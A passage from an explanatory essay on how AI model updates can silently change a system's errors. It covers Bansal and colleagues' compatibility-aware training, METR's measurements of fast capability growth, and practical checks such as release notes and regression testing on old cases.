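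The game's payoffs explain why. A worker who knows the old errors perfectly earns an average of 3.2 cents a round. If they miss a compatible update, they still earn 3.2 cents, and learning the new errors would add only 0.2. If they miss an incompatible update and the new errors don't overlap with the old ones, they earn only 0.2 cents. These figures follow from the payoffs and are not in the paper, but they show that a user can lose much more from an unnoticed update than gain from it.

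Workers in the game saw the result of every decision, so they soon noticed that something had changed. A doctor who has to wait 30 days for each outcome would take much longer to notice.

### The trade-off with accuracy

Ordinary training does nothing to keep updates compatible. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict whether convicts would reoffend, whether borrowers would repay loans and whether patients would die in hospital. They trained an old version of each on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000. The new versions were more accurate, but their compatibility scores, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Real products seldom start from 200 examples, so their updates may be less disruptive.

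Training normally works by giving the model a penalty for each prediction, which is larger the less likely the model thought the right answer was. To make updates compatible, Bansal and colleagues add a second penalty:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × extra penalty

The extra penalty equals the ordinary one in cases the old version got right and is zero in all others. If λ is 1, a mistake on a case the old version got right counts double. A larger λ puts more weight on preserving the old version's successes, which leaves less room for the new version to improve elsewhere.

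On all three tasks, developers could at first make the update considerably more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but beyond a certain point, further gains in compatibility brought larger losses of accuracy. Two alternative penalties that favored matching the old version's outputs did worse, partly because matching can preserve the old version's mistakes as well as its successes.

A developer could also tailor updates to different users. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) found that this can improve the trade-off, though the benefit varied widely. Its "users" were groups in a dataset, such as husbands and unmarried people, so the study doesn't show how real users would respond. Tailoring also means that hospital colleagues whose versions make different errors can no longer warn each other about them.

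### How fast a mental model goes out of date

The doctor in the example needed a year to learn the readmission program's errors. Some AI systems now change a great deal in that time. METR tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR's original measurements showed this length doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, it grows eightfold in a year. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

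Even people who follow AI for a living have trouble keeping up. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI would be able to complete 24-hour software tasks by the end of the year. The best model at the time could complete tasks of about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, could complete tasks of an estimated 12 hours. By early March, Cotra called the forecast "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The measurements are uncertain, though, and the plausible range for the 12-hour model was about 5 to 66 hours.

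These figures concern software, and a hospital's X-ray tool may change much more slowly. Progress is also uneven within a single model. According to Newsroom America, models remained weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. A programmer who sees a new model write much better code may be wrong to assume that its advice on what to build has improved as much.

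Rapid improvement mostly leaves users with outdated distrust, whereas the doctor had outdated trust. Distrust is harder to correct because a programmer who has stopped giving a tool a certain kind of task will never see it succeed, while a doctor who wrongly trusts the new version will eventually see some patients come back. One participant in METR's first trial noticed the change because they kept using the tools. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, this developer could believe that AI had slowed them down a few months earlier, but found that much harder to believe of the newer models.

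### Retraining, release notes and repeated testing

One of the AI experts in Thailand wanted training "every time new software is installed". This may be feasible, since a doctor who practices on 50 cases at two minutes each, with a new version every two and a half months, would spend about eight hours a year on it. Bansal and colleagues are more doubtful, because experts may not have time for repeated retraining, an update can change a system's errors in many places at once, and someone has to work out what changed before anyone can teach it.

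Release notes take less time, but they need to include the program's new errors. If a note reports only that accuracy has risen from 95 to 98 percent, it would be true but would encourage the doctor to trust the program even more. Adding that the program now makes errors on elderly patients would tell the doctor whom to check. The woodpecker experiment suggests that a short warning like this can work if the reader can find the right answer. But nearly half of the pathologists in the prostate study did not mention their one-sentence rule when asked what they remembered, so the warning should probably also appear beside the affected cases.

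The hospital may have to find the new errors itself. It can keep a set of old cases with known outcomes, run both versions on them, and list every case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. This takes hardly any of the doctors' time. With 1,000 old cases, the hospital in the example would find 20 new errors and see immediately that all the patients were elderly. With 100 cases, it would expect to find only two, and the fact that both patients were elderly could easily look like a coincidence.

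Doctors could then practice on the 20 cases, mixed with cases of elderly patients that the new version still gets right. Repeating the error prediction test would show whether they had learned the change. If a hospital finds too many new errors in cases its doctors don't check, it could also delay the update until they have practiced.

A programmer can do something similar on a small scale by keeping a list of tasks the tool failed at and retrying them after each release. To test a belief about how AI affects their speed, the programmer can copy METR's method by listing a batch of similar tasks, tossing a coin for each to decide whether to use AI, and timing them all. A few dozen tasks will reveal only a large difference, and the programmer has to be willing to do about half of them without AI.
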